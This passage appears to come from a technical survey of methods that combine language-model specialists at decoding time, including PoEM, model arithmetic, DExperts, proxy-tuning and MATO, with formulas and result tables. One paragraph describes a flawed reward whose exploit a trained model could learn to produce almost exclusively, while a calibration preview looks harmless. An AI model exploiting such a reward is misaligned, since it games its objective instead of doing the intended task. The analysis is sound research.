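Two rewards may partly measure the same thing, as average word length and the share of long words do. If the specialists are exact, the formula handles this correctly, but users can misjudge what their weights emphasise. A user who gives a third of the weight to each of these two rewards and a third to humour puts two thirds on long words.

Combining specialists is harder when they share a side effect of training. Suppose training for either of two unrelated rewards also makes responses more formal, though neither reward measures formality. Write specialist 1's log-ratio as a + c and specialist 2's as b + c, where a and b are the intended changes and c is the side effect. Their average is ½a + ½b + c, which halves each intended change but leaves the side effect at full strength. Scaling up the average to restore the intended changes also enlarges the side effect.

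### PoEM: predicting what training would produce

Hamidieh and colleagues published PoEM (Product of Experts Mixing) in September 2026. The method uses the product rule to predict the model that reinforcement learning would produce for a new reward. Their paper is also the most direct test of how well the rule works with real specialists, because they trained the corresponding model for every prediction and compared the two.

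Write φ_k for the log-ratio of specialist k. At each token, PoEM adds a weighted sum of the log-ratios to the reference model's log-probabilities and applies a softmax:

log π_ref + γ Σ_k α_k φ_k

Like λ in decoding-time realignment, the composition strength γ changes the effective penalty strength, which becomes β/γ. When γ = 1 and the weights sum to 1, this is the rule MOD uses.

The user of PoEM supplies a reward function instead of weights. The method uses this reward to score a calibration set of a few hundred prompts with several responses each, then estimates the weights α_k from the scores. It can estimate them in two ways, both of which first subtract each prompt's average score.

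1. If the specialists' reward functions are available, they score the same responses, and a regression finds the weighted sum of these scores that comes closest to the new reward.
2. If only the models are available, the regression uses β times the log-ratios in place of the reward scores.

Both are ridge regressions, which add a small multiple of the sum of squared weights to the squared error. When two rewards give nearly identical scores, ordinary least squares, which lacks this penalty, can return weights such as 10 and −9, whose effects almost cancel on the calibration data. Used as exponents in decoding, those weights would magnify every small error in the two models.

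The second approach has an advantage over the first because it uses what the specialists learned instead of what their developers intended. If a specialist's training stopped halfway to its target, its log-ratio is half the intended size, and the regression can double its weight. However, this approach requires running every specialist on the calibration set.

About 100 prompts with four responses each were enough to estimate the weights. Weights from 100 prompts had a cosine similarity (1 means the same proportions) of 0.97 to those from all 323 prompts for specialists trained with DPO, and 0.94 for specialists trained with reinforcement learning. With 25 prompts, the similarities were 0.85 and 0.74. Subtracting the prompt averages is essential. When the researchers used 320 prompts with a single response each, where subtracting the average would leave only zeros, the similarities fell to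 0.80 and 0.38.

### Why averaging weakens the effect

Unrelated log-ratios partly cancel when averaged, so a blend usually stays closer to the reference model than its specialists do. How much closer depends on the number of specialists.

Suppose k specialists have uncorrelated log-ratios with the same typical size s, measured as the root mean square after subtracting each prompt's average. The mean squares of uncorrelated quantities add, so the equal-weight average of the log-ratios has mean square k × (s/k)² = s²/k and typical size s/√k. Restoring the original size means multiplying the average by √k, which is 2 for four specialists and 4 for sixteen.

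Correlation and unequal weights both reduce the factor. If every pair of log-ratios has a correlation of 0.1, sixteen specialists need a factor of only 2.5. For two uncorrelated specialists, the factor is 1.16 with weights of 0.85 and 0.15, compared with 1.41 with equal weights.

An exactly penalised objective needs no correction. The average of four unrelated rewards has half the standard deviation of each one, and the optimum for such a weak reward should stay close to the reference model. But some training methods discard the reward's scale, as DPO does on ranked pairs. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, discards it by sampling a group of responses to each prompt and dividing their rewards by the group's standard deviation. That standard deviation is also halved when the four rewards are averaged, so the division cancels the weakening.

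As a rough guide, the gain in reward is proportional to the size of a small move. The plain average of four unrelated specialists should then recover about half of the gain that direct training achieves, and the average of eight about a third. Hamidieh and colleagues did find that recovery at γ = 1 drops once a combination has more than two rewards. They therefore set the strength to

γ = √( Σ_k |α_k| s_k² / S² )

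where s_k is the typical size of specialist k's log-ratio, S is the typical size of the weighted average, and the absolute weights sum to 1. For uncorrelated specialists of equal size and equal weight, this is √k. The calculation uses only log-ratios on responses from the reference model, so it needs no extra training and no reward scores.

In the experiments, this factor followed the value for independent specialists up to four rewards and fell below it for larger combinations, where the specialists overlap. With four or more rewards, rescaling closed most of the gap to the trained models for GRPO specialists and about half of it for DPO specialists. PPO keeps the reward's scale when the penalty is part of the reward, and in that case the researchers left γ at 1. Users who blend GRPO or DPO specialists with weights that haven't been rescaled can therefore expect a milder result than retraining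 would give.

### Results on combined rewards

Most of the experiments start from Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, and train a small adapter for each reward. One group of these specialists was trained on 20 programmatic rewards, once with GRPO and once with DPO. Each of 32 combined rewards mixes 2 to 16 of these 20 rewards. Other groups were trained on published reward models with PPO. The target for each combined reward was a model trained directly on it.

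The main measure is recovery, the share of the trained model's gain in reward that PoEM achieves, so the reference model scores 0 and the trained model scores 1. The reward error is the absolute difference between recovery and 1. The second measure is the KL divergence from the trained model to PoEM, divided by the KL divergence from the trained model to the reference model. A value below 1 means PoEM is closer to the trained model than the reference model is. The table gives medians. PoEM's strength is rescaled in the first two rows and set to 1 in the others. The last two columns use the true weights of the combined reward.

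| Specialists | Combined rewards | Error, fitted weights | Error, true weights | Error, second training run | Relative KL | Closer than the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmatic, GRPO | 32 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 32 of 32 |
| Programmatic, DPO | 32 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 1.05 | 13 of 32 |
| Four general reward models, PPO | 8 | 0.05 | 0.08 | – | 0.29 | 8 of 8 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, PPO | 3 | 0.07 | 0.22 | – | 0.58 | 3 of 3 |

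The second training run repeats the direct training with a different random seed, which shows how much the outcome varies by chance. For GRPO, the researchers did this for nine of the combined rewards. PoEM and the second run had the same median error on those nine, though the second run came closer on six.

The simplest baseline, using only the specialist with the largest weight, does about as well as PoEM on the GRPO rewards. Many of the combined rewards have one dominant weight, and a single specialist is a reasonable substitute for blending in those cases. A fairer test of blending is whether it gets several behaviours right at once.

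The mathematics experiment tests this with two specialists, one for correct answers and one for short responses, at three weightings. PoEM's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained model's, and its average response length was within 15 tokens. The best single specialist was off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens. The researchers used the rescaled strength, although they had removed the division by the standard deviation from this training recipe. The derivation of the factor doesn't cover training without that division, so the close match is an empirical result.

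In a tool-calling experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, one specialist learned to make correct calls to software tools and the other to keep its reasoning short. The combined reward was correctness plus w times shortness, with w from 0.25 to 4. These weights sum to 1 + w, so the reference model enters with an exponent of −w. At γ = 1, PoEM recovered all of the reward gain at the three larger values of w, but at the two largest its reasoning was shorter than that of the model trained on the combined reward. Its distribution also moved further from the trained model's as w grew. With normalised weights and the rescaled strength, PoEM recovered less reward but was closer to the trained model than either specialist was at every value of w, so a user has to choose between matching the trained model's reward and matching its behaviour.

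With DPO specialists, PoEM again matched the trained models' reward, about as well as with GRPO, but it was closer to them than the reference model was in only 13 of 32 cases. DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, not from samples of the model it is training. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that combinations of models trained this way may reach the right reward without reproducing the trained distribution. When downloaded DPO models are combined, a high reward score is therefore not evidence that the text resembles what retraining would give.

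These are small models, and the evaluation on programmatic rewards used only 30 prompts, with responses of up to 96 tokens. The experiments did not include larger models or longer training.

### Fewer directions than rewards

A new reward is rarely an exact weighted sum of the rewards that existing specialists were trained on. PoEM can still work if a model trained on the new reward would have a log-ratio close to a weighted sum of the specialists' log-ratios. To see how likely this is, Hamidieh and colleagues counted how many independent directions the specialists cover.

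Effective rank, which is computed from the share of variance along each principal direction, equals 20 if twenty directions carry equal variance and 1 if a single direction carries all of it. For the 20 GRPO specialists, the parameter changes were close to full rank, so the models' parameters looked nearly unrelated. But their log-ratios had only about half as many effective directions as the rewards used to train them.

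The same pattern appeared for ten specialists trained on reward models from different groups. The researchers held out each specialist in turn. The log-ratios of the other nine explained a median of 88% of the variation in its log-ratio, while their rewards explained only 50% of the variation in its reward. The gap depends on which responses are used to measure it. For four specialists trained on similar reward models, the log-ratios had a lower rank than the rewards only on responses from the reference model.

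Hamidieh and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the overlap. Reinforcement learning may change a model in certain ways whatever the reward, the reference model may have only a few behaviours that are easy to amplify, or different rewards may favour the same behaviours. If the first is right, part of the overlap is the kind of side effect described above. That would help PoEM imitate a trained model, which has the same side effect, but not help a user who wants only the intended change.

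### Rewards outside the existing set

Even if a good combination exists, PoEM has to find it from the reward alone. The coverage score estimates in advance whether it can. The researchers fit the weights on one part of the calibration set and test them on the rest:

coverage = 1 − Σ (r − β Σ_k α_k φ_k)² / Σ r²

Here r is the new reward's score for a response, and both r and the log-ratios are measured relative to their averages for the prompt. Suppose four responses score 2, −1, 0 and −1, and the specialists' weighted log-ratios predict 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The squared errors sum to 1 and the squared scores to 6, so coverage is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. A coverage of 0 means the specialists predict the differences between responses no better than assuming all responses score the same.

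To test the score, Hamidieh and colleagues treated each specialist in three groups as the unknown target and predicted it from the others. They counted a reward as covered if its score was above 0.3. All scores for the ten reward-model specialists were below 0.3, so the team used a variant of the score and split the group at its median. The recovery and relative KL figures are medians.

| Specialists | Covered: recovery | Covered: relative KL | Not covered: recovery | Not covered: relative KL |
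|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmatic, GRPO | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 1.04 |
| Programmatic, DPO | 0.69 | 1.28 | 0.29 | 2.01 |
| Ten reward models, PPO | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.99 |

Even for covered rewards, recovery is well below what PoEM achieves on combined rewards. But predictions rarely fail completely when coverage is high. Only 3 of the 23 covered predictions neither recovered half of the gain nor ended closer to the trained model than the reference model was, compared with 15 of the 27 uncovered ones. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the threshold of 0.3 came from an earlier test on the same specialists.

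The threshold also doesn't transfer between groups. For the four specialists trained on similar reward models, coverage was below 0.12 for every held-out reward, yet PoEM recovered 0.56 to 0.83 of the gain. The reward models largely agree, so moving towards one also raises the scores from the others, even though the log-ratios predict individual scores poorly. Low coverage is therefore a sign that the method may fail, but it doesn't prove that it will.

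Higher composition strength does not make up for low coverage. With GRPO specialists, raising γ from 0.5 to 2 increased median recovery from 0.18 to 0.64 for covered rewards, while uncovered rewards reached only 0.26. On the less-covered half of the reward-model group, tuning γ separately for each reward against the trained model raised recovery to 0.67. But the blend was then twice as far from the trained model as the reference model was, so it earned the reward in a different way.

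Which specialists are available matters more than how many there are. In one experiment, the target was a model trained on Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Five specialists trained on smaller reward models from the same family recovered all of the gain, and on 325 of 347 prompts their combination was closer to the target than a second training run. Nine specialists trained on reward models from other groups recovered only 0.60 of the gain. Best-of-16, which draws sixteen responses from the reference model and keeps the one that the new reward scores highest, recovered 0.70. Combining all fourteen specialists recovered 0.88, which was worse than using the best one alone. This experiment has only one target, but it is plausible that smaller versions of a large reward model make good specialists for predicting it.

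Across the ten reward-model specialists, PoEM recovered a median of 0.56, compared with 0.44 for the top specialist, 0.50 for equal weights and 0.60 for best-of-16. Best-of-16 has to score every response it generates with the new reward, whereas PoEM uses the new reward only on the calibration set.

Coverage can also be high when the prediction is badly wrong, because it averages only over the responses in the calibration set. Suppose the new reward has a flaw, and a response that exploits it earns 10β more than the specialists predict. If the blend produces this response once in a thousand times, a calibration set of 400 responses won't include it about two times in three, and coverage won't change. But the exact optimum for the new reward would give the response a probability of about 0.96, because the extra reward multiplies its weight by exp(10), or about 22,000. PoEM's preview would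 look harmless, even though training on the reward could teach a model to give almost nothing but the exploit.

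## Model arithmetic and other formulas over output distributions

PoEM adds the weighted log-ratios of trained specialists to a reference model's log-probabilities. The same arithmetic works even if the inputs weren't trained on a reward. A term can come from a model given a toxic prompt, a small fine-tuned model or a text classifier, and it can be subtracted. Dekoninck and colleagues' model arithmetic framework gives such formulas a common notation and a justification that doesn't involve rewards.

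### The weighted-KL theorem

At each step the framework looks for a next-token distribution P, given input distributions Q_1, …, Q_n. Like a logarithmic opinion pool, P minimises a weighted sum of KL divergences to the inputs. The difference is that a weight may be negative and may vary from token to token. The weighted divergence is

KL_f(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) f(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

where f(x) sets how much token x counts. If f is a constant λ, this is λ times the ordinary divergence. Let S be the sum of the weights, Σ_i f_i(x). If S is positive and the same for every token, the minimiser of Σ_i KL_{f_i}(P‖Q_i) is

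P*(x) = softmax( (1/S) Σ_i f_i(x) log Q_i(x) )

The proof collects the terms with log P, which turns the objective into S × KL(P‖P*) plus a constant. This explains the two conditions. If S varied between tokens, the terms would not combine into a single divergence. If S were negative, the best P would be as far from P* as possible, with all its probability on the token that is least likely under P*. If S were zero, the log P term would vanish and the best P would have all its probability on the token with the highest weighted sum.

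### Linear combinations and the hidden division

Dekoninck and colleagues write the solution as a formula such as M_1 + M_2 or M − 0.6 M_toxic, leaving out the division by S. With the division by 2 included, M_1 + M_2 is the equal-weight geometric mixture, not the product of probabilities that a plain sum of logits would give. Doubling both coefficients therefore doesn't change the result.

A user who wants the plain product can write M_1 + M_2 − U, where U is the uniform distribution. Subtracting U lowers S from 2 to 1 and affects every token equally. If both models came from the same reference model and the user wants the sum of their rewards, the formula is M_1 + M_2 − M_ref, which is the rule π_1π_2/π_ref from the worked example with three answers.

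Dividing by S matters most when S is small. In M − 0.6 M_toxic, S is 0.4, so the exponents are 2.5 on M and −1.5 on M_toxic. Raising the coefficient from 0.6 to 0.9 makes them 10 and −9. A modest change in the formula's coefficient can therefore change the output a lot.

### Classifiers

A classifier C estimates the probability that a text has some attribute, such as formality. It has no next-token distribution of its own, so the framework builds one, Q_C(x), proportional to the classifier's score for the text with token x added. Minimising the expected −log C is the same as minimising

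KL(P‖Q_C) − KL(P‖U)

A term λC adds λ log C to each token's score and leaves S unchanged, because the weights 1 and −1 sum to zero.

Suppose a model gives "A", "Oh" and "Greetings" probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 as the first token of an answer, and a formality classifier scores them 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9. The formula M + C multiplies each probability by its score and renormalises, giving 0.893, 0.093 and 0.014. In a formula with three language models, each with coefficient 1, the division by 3 would reduce the classifier's exponent to a third.

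Scoring every token in a vocabulary would take tens of thousands of classifier runs per step. Dekoninck and colleagues score only the k most likely tokens and give the rest the classifier's score for the text so far. With k = 2 in the example and a score of 0.5 for the text so far, "Greetings" would get 0.008 instead of 0.014.

### Unions

The third operator, the union, avoids the veto effect of geometric mixtures. It sets f_1 to 1 for tokens that are more probable under Q_1 than under Q_2 and to 0 for the rest, with f_2 = 1 − f_1. S is therefore 1, and the solution is the larger of the two probabilities, renormalised. Swapping f_1 and f_2 gives an intersection, which takes the smaller probability.

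The table shows invented probabilities that two models, one playing a human and one playing an alien, might assign to the first token of an answer to "What is a UFO?"

| Distribution | A | Oh | Greetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| M_human | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| M_alien | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| M_human + M_alien | 0.505 | 0.325 | 0.171 |
| union(M_human, M_alien) | 0.391 | 0.162 | 0.447 |
| M_human − 0.5 M_alien | 0.853 | 0.146 | 0.00002 |
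| M_human − 0.5 union(M_human, M_alien) | 0.707 | 0.293 | 0.0001 |

The union keeps "Greetings" as a likely opening. If we take the larger of the two models' probabilities for each token, the sum over all tokens is at most 2. After normalization, every token therefore keeps at least half of its higher probability, so neither model can rule out a token that the other considers likely, as is also true of the linear pool. Dekoninck and colleagues found the same contrast with Llama-2-Chat-13b. The linear combination of a human and an alien persona sounded mostly human, and a prompt asking for both produced text that sounded only alien, while the union mixed the two.

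The last two rows show the operator's other use. Both formulas steer away from M_alien, but the linear one also changes the ratio between "A" and "Oh", neither of which M_alien rates higher than M_human. The union formula lowers only the tokens that M_alien does rate higher, and leaves the ratios between the other tokens unchanged. This helps when an unwanted attribute shows up in a few tokens.

### Prompts as models

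One network under two prompts counts as two models, so some formulas need no training at all. Classifier-free guidance, which began in image generation, compares a model's predictions with and without a prompt and exaggerates the difference:

M + γ (M_a − M)

Here M_a is the model with the prompt and γ is the strength. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary prompting, and higher values strengthen the prompt's effect. The operation is the same as decoding-time realignment, with a prompt in place of reward training. Dekoninck and colleagues give the example 2M_formal − M, where γ = 2. Asked for something interesting about pandas, the formally prompted model opens with "Certainly!", while the formula produces "Certainly, user" and the animal's Latin name.

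Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) applied the method to text in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*. They report that it improved Pythia, GPT-2 and LLaMA models on question answering, reasoning, code and translation about as much as doubling the number of parameters would. In a human evaluation, there was a 75% preference for the assistant GPT4All with guidance over the same assistant without it.

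PREADD, a 2023 method, steers away from a prompt instead. Its formula is M − λM_toxic, where M_toxic is the same model prompted with a sentence announcing a threatening and profane conversation. At λ = 0.6, dividing by the sum of the coefficients, 0.4, gives M + 1.5(M − M_toxic), which is guidance with γ = −1.5.

### Experts and anti-experts

Small fine-tuned models can do the same job as prompts. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, add the difference between two of them to a base model:

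M + α (m⁺ − m⁻)

The expert m⁺ was trained on text with a desirable attribute and the anti-expert m⁻ on text without it. The coefficients sum to 1 for any α. Before adding the difference, the decoder discards all tokens outside the base model's nucleus, the smallest set of tokens with a total probability of at least 0.9. This prevents a noisy ratio between two tiny probabilities from promoting a token that is very unlikely under the base model. Such ratios are how large values of λ damaged the text in decoding-time realignment.

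To reduce toxicity, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models on online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, and used them to steer GPT-2 Large with α = 2. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Perplexity, a rough measure of fluency, is the exponential of the average log loss per token under a larger model, so lower values mean more predictable text.

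| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GPT-2 trained further on the least toxic web text | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi (steering by class probabilities from a small model) | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| Anti-expert only: (1 + α)M − αm⁻ | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The anti-expert-only row shows why the expert is useful even though it generates poor text on its own. Both small models learned from internet comments, so their difference cancels the style of internet comments and leaves mostly the toxicity. Without the expert, the formula also steers away from everything else that distinguishes comments from GPT-2's ordinary text, and perplexity rises. Fine-tuning for three minutes on about 650 toxic comments was enough to reduce toxicity to about GeDi's level.

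Human raters saw a smaller effect than the automatic classifier, Perspective API. They judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, and rated the two equally fluent. Perspective API is also known to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities.

The same formula controls sentiment, but stronger steering reduces fluency. At α = 3.2, GPT-2 Large continued 36% of negative prompts positively, compared with none without steering, and perplexity on the sentiment task rose from 29 to 46. The researchers stopped at 3.2 because beyond it each further gain in sentiment came with a larger loss of fluency. In a sentence-rewriting experiment, steering at α = −4 kept the cats in "I love cats and seeing them play with yarn" but had them play with rotten cereal.

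### Proxy-tuning

Alisa Liu also led the work that applied this formula to whole training recipes. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, set α to 1 and use a small chat model and its untuned version to steer a much larger untuned model:

M_large + m_tuned − m_untuned

The method needs only the large model's predictions, not its parameters. All three models must normally share a vocabulary, but *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) reports that the idea also works across vocabularies. In its experiments, a pair of 1B OLMo2 models steered Llama-3.1-8B to better results than either the untuned 8B model or the small tuned model.

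The main experiment steers Llama-2 70B with the 7B chat model.

| Benchmark | 7B chat model | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (open-ended instructions, win rate) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM (school mathematics) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen (toxic responses, lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
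| TruthfulQA, open answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closes 88% of the gap between the untuned and the chat model, averaged over the five rows. However, the untuned model is a very weak starting point because it mostly doesn't answer the question, and the 7B chat model alone closes about 76% of the same gap. Proxy-tuning's real contribution is its improvement over that small model. This improvement is clear in four rows, but on mathematics proxy-tuning still covers only about half of the distance.

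The advantage disappears on code. With a 7B coding model as the expert, the proxy-tuned 13B model solved 65.7% of the CodexEval problems (counting a problem as solved if any of ten attempts works), while the expert alone solved 68.9%. The formula can be rearranged as the small expert plus (M_large − m_untuned), which represents the benefit of general pre-training at a larger scale. Liu and colleagues suspect that this benefit adds little once a model has specialised.

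They also varied a strength factor α on TruthfulQA from 0.2 to 2. Truthfulness rose throughout this range, but informativeness peaked at 0.4, probably because a strongly steered model declines more questions.

Shi and colleagues extend proxy-tuning to several objectives. With small specialists m_i, one small reference model m_ref and weights that sum to 1, the formula is

M_large + Σ_i w_i m_i − m_ref

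The formula's coefficients again sum to 1. In the earlier three-answer example, the two specialists' combined ratio to the reference model at equal weights is proportional to (1, 1.414, 2). If the large model starts at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the formula gives (0.490, 0.347, 0.163). Training the large model on the averaged reward at the same β would give exactly this distribution, because the log-ratios of exact specialists encode the reward. The log-ratios of real specialists also include the small model's mistakes and tendencies, which then affect the large model's output.

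### Optimal for which objective

The weighted-KL theorem applies to any list of distributions that give every token a nonzero probability, as long as the coefficients meet the condition on S, so it gives no reason to prefer one formula over another. M − 0.6 M_toxic is optimal for staying close to M while moving away from M_toxic, and the union formula is optimal for a different weighted objective. Experiments are needed to tell whether either one produces good replies.

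The guarantee also covers only one token at a time, given the text so far. Multi-objective decoding has a theoretically derived target distribution over complete responses, which token-by-token decoding approximates. Model arithmetic has no such target and is defined only for each next token.

A linear formula can be interpreted in terms of rewards only if its inputs are penalised optima that meet the conditions of the earlier derivation. One can still define the implicit reward β(log M_a − log M) for a prompted model, but no training tied it to the attribute in the prompt, so it measures whatever the prompt changes. The union formula doesn't have this interpretation even with exact specialists. In a linear formula, the log-ratios of successive tokens add up to the log-ratio of the whole response, so an increase at one token can offset a decrease at another. The union formula penalises the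 increases and ignores the decreases, so its effect depends on how the text is split into tokens.

### Toxicity against earlier methods

Dekoninck and colleagues tested their formulas on 2,000 toxic messages from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Untuned language models wrote replies of up to 32 tokens, and Perspective API scored their toxicity from 0 to 1. They measured perplexity relative to the unsteered model M. FUDGE, an earlier method, uses a classifier trained to evaluate partial texts.

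| Formula | Llama-2-13b: toxicity | Llama-2-13b: perplexity | Pythia-12b: toxicity | Pythia-12b: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.288 | 13.46 | 0.264 | 22.90 |
| FUDGE: M + C | 0.234 | 14.71 | 0.212 | 24.36 |
| PREADD: M − 0.6 M_toxic | 0.208 | 12.73 | 0.183 | 32.38 |
| M − 0.96 union(M_toxic, M) | 0.201 | 11.08 | 0.170 | 22.87 |
| M − 0.96 union(M_toxic, M) + 0.04 C | 0.172 | 11.40 | 0.148 | 23.93 |
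| M − 0.99 union(M_toxic, M) + 0.01 C | 0.162 | 12.85 | 0.150 | 28.01 |

The hidden division makes these formulas much stronger than they look. With a coefficient of 0.96, S is 0.04 and the fourth row works out as

M × min(1, M/M_toxic)^24

A token that the toxic prompt makes 10% more likely keeps only a tenth of its probability. The formula nearly bans every token that the toxic prompt favours and does not penalise the rest. At 0.99 the exponent is 99, and perplexity rises on both models. The classifier's coefficient of 0.04 also becomes 1 after the division, so the fifth row combines the union formula with FUDGE at full strength.

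The steered replies may have low perplexity partly because they are bland. On Llama-2-13b, their perplexity under M is 11.08, compared with 13.46 for M's own replies, a difference that is hard to explain by fluency alone.

GPT-4 compared the union formula's replies with PREADD's for toxicity and relevance. On Llama-2-13b it preferred the union 40% of the time and PREADD 38%, a difference that could easily be chance. The union led by 8 percentage points on Pythia-12b and 9 on MPT-7b. With the classifier added, the Llama-2-13b figures were 43% for the union and 35% for PREADD.

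The results depend on how well the model follows the toxic prompt. On the smallest GPT-2 model, FUDGE did slightly better than both prompt-based formulas, with a toxicity of 0.27 against 0.28, probably because the model hardly reacts to the prompt. In another test, the models had to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone. The union alone had lower sentiment scores than PREADD on two of three models, though its text was more fluent. The union with a classifier had the highest sentiment scores on all three.

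### Controlling several attributes at once

A second experiment tests whether each coefficient controls its own attribute when several are active. One of the two formulas was

λ_1 M_happy + λ_2 M_simple + λ_3 union(M_helpful, M_sports) + (1 − λ_3) M_helpful

where each term is Llama-2-Chat-13b under a different system prompt. The other formula combined formality, simplicity and a classifier for educational content. Dekoninck and colleagues varied one coefficient at a time, kept the others at 1, and measured the attribute in responses to 1,000 instructions.

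Each attribute rose smoothly with its coefficient, and all but sports rose nearly linearly. Sports content stayed low until λ_3 passed about three, then rose above the level achieved by a sports prompt alone. By then the coefficient on M_helpful was strongly negative and suppressed everything that the sports persona didn't share.

The text generally stayed fluent, with perplexity never above 6.2, compared with 4.8 for the least fluent single prompt. However, nonexistent words occasionally appeared when the educational classifier had a coefficient of 12, which corresponds to an exponent of 4 because S is 3 in that formula. A language model assigns nonsense words a low probability, but a classifier that scores only the topic doesn't penalize them.

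These experiments measure control over each attribute separately, so they don't show how much happiness the text loses when a user asks for more simplicity. The Pareto frontiers in multi-objective decoding show that trade-off.

### Objectives from the model's own prompts

*MATO* relies most heavily on prompts, using a single model with no specialists or reward models. The user describes each preference in words, such as "use concise language", and gives it a weight. The surrogate reward for each token under a preference is β times the log-ratio of the token's probability with that preference in the prompt to its probability without it. The weighted combination of these rewards gives a geometric mixture of the model's output distributions under the different prompts.

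Two additions distinguish it from the plain mixture. The first adjusts the weights during generation. The method adds up each preference's surrogate reward over the text so far, R_k, and uses

w_k ∝ w_k(initial) × exp(−R_k/τ)

so that preferences that have fallen behind get more weight. The constant τ limits how far the weights can drift from the user's. With τ = 1, a lead of 2 for one of two equally weighted preferences reduces its weight from 0.50 to 0.12.

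The second addition multiplies the mixture by the model's distribution under a prompt that lists all the preferences, then amplifies the result with 80 small optimisation steps per token. By the published equations, these steps reduce to a single formula. Each update only adds multiples of log π′ and log π_ref, where π′ is the distribution before the steps and π_ref is the unprompted model, so the result is always π′^(1+e)/π_ref^e. With the paper's settings, e is about 0.93, which makes this classifier-free guidance with a γ of about 1.93. More steps would bring e closer to 1.

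The exponents also sharpen the output distribution. If none of the prompts had any effect, π′ would be the square of π_ref and the final distribution would be π_ref^2.93, equivalent to sampling from π_ref at a temperature of 0.34. Some of the method's advantage may therefore come from choosing more probable tokens rather than from balancing the objectives better.

The main test used 945 queries with four preferences each, such as tone, level of expertise and kind of detail. GPT-4o graded every response from 1 to 5 on each preference. OPAD is an earlier method that amplifies the effect of a single combined prompt.

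| Method | Qwen3-8B: average | Qwen3-8B: lowest of the four | Llama-3.2-1B: average | Llama-3.2-1B: lowest of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences in the prompt | 3.66 | 2.34 | 2.78 | 1.69 |
| All preferences in one prompt | 4.19 | 3.23 | 3.07 | 2.00 |
| OPAD | 4.28 | 3.39 | 2.99 | 1.88 |
| MATO | 4.30 | 3.42 | 3.23 | 2.25 |

On the larger model, stating the preferences gives most of the gain, and MATO is barely ahead of OPAD. Its lead in average score is at most 0.02 points with two or four preferences, and between 0.16 and 0.23 with six, eight or ten. In a smaller test with Qwen3-0.6B, removing both additions lowered the average from 2.99 to 2.73. One combined prompt scored 2.78 in the main test, so the plain geometric mixture of prompts seems to contribute little by itself.

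The surrogate reward is also a questionable basis for changing the weights. Each reward contains an unknown constant, which cancels when a decoder mixes specialists with fixed weights. The constants matter when the decoder compares rewards to adjust the weights, and the paper acknowledges that its derivation doesn't establish that the scales are comparable. Suppose a user asks for inoffensive language and the model would have been inoffensive anyway. The prompt barely changes any probabilities, so the log-ratio for that preference stays near zero. The preference then appears less satisfied than the others, and its weight rises at the expense of preferences that needed it.

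The researchers checked the surrogate against two language-model judges. It ranked the preferences in the same order as the judges 66% to 72% of the time. A running total keeps early imbalances for the rest of the response. Replacing it with a moving average that gradually forgets earlier tokens raised the average score from 2.76 to 2.88 on 100 queries and the lowest score from 1.87 to 1.90.

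## Steering one frozen model with several reward or value models

The MATO method gets its signal for each objective from a prompt. Most methods that keep one language model frozen instead train a separate scorer for each objective. For every candidate token v, the decoder adds a weighted sum of the scores to the frozen model's log-probability and applies a softmax to the result:

log π_ref(v | h) + λ Σ_i w_i V_i(hv)

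Here h is the text so far, hv is the text with v added, V_i is the scorer for objective i, and λ sets how strongly the scores count. The user can change the weights w_i at any time. The scorers can be far smaller than the language model, which helps people who can't afford to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model.

### When steering equals mixing

The soft value of a text is the best score, reward minus penalty, that any model could reach from it. If the scorers supply soft values and λ = 1/β, the steering rule gives the same distribution as a token-level mixture of exact specialists, including the mixture's bias towards openings after which the specialists disagree. A specialist can also be turned into a scorer by using β times its log-ratio for a token as that token's score.

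In controlled decoding, Mudgal and colleagues instead define the value of a partial response as the average reward of the responses that the frozen model would go on to write. They prove that the steering rule then maximises a narrower objective, the expected reward minus a KL penalty for the next token only, assuming that the frozen model writes everything after that token without steering.

Average rewards have an advantage with several objectives because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. The weighted sum of the value models for separate rewards is therefore exactly the value model for the combined reward, whereas adding soft values overestimates the combined value. In the example with "Possibly" and "Definitely", the average of each reward after "Definitely" is 0, so a controlled decoder starts with "Definitely" half of the time. For equal weights this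 is optimal, while the mixture of exact specialists starts with "Definitely" 62.5% of the time and scores 0.032 below the optimum. For reward 1 alone, the specialist is exact and the controlled decoder scores 0.032 below the optimum, because its value for "Definitely" does not account for steering the next token too.

### Training a scorer for unfinished text

An ordinary reward model scores complete responses, but decoding requires scores for partial ones. Mudgal and colleagues call their scorer for partial responses a prefix scorer and train it in two ways.

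In the first, CD-FUDGE, the frozen model writes a response, the reward function grades it, and the scorer learns to predict this grade from every prefix of the response. Because many responses share the same early tokens, minimizing the squared error moves the prediction for a shared prefix towards the average grade of those responses.

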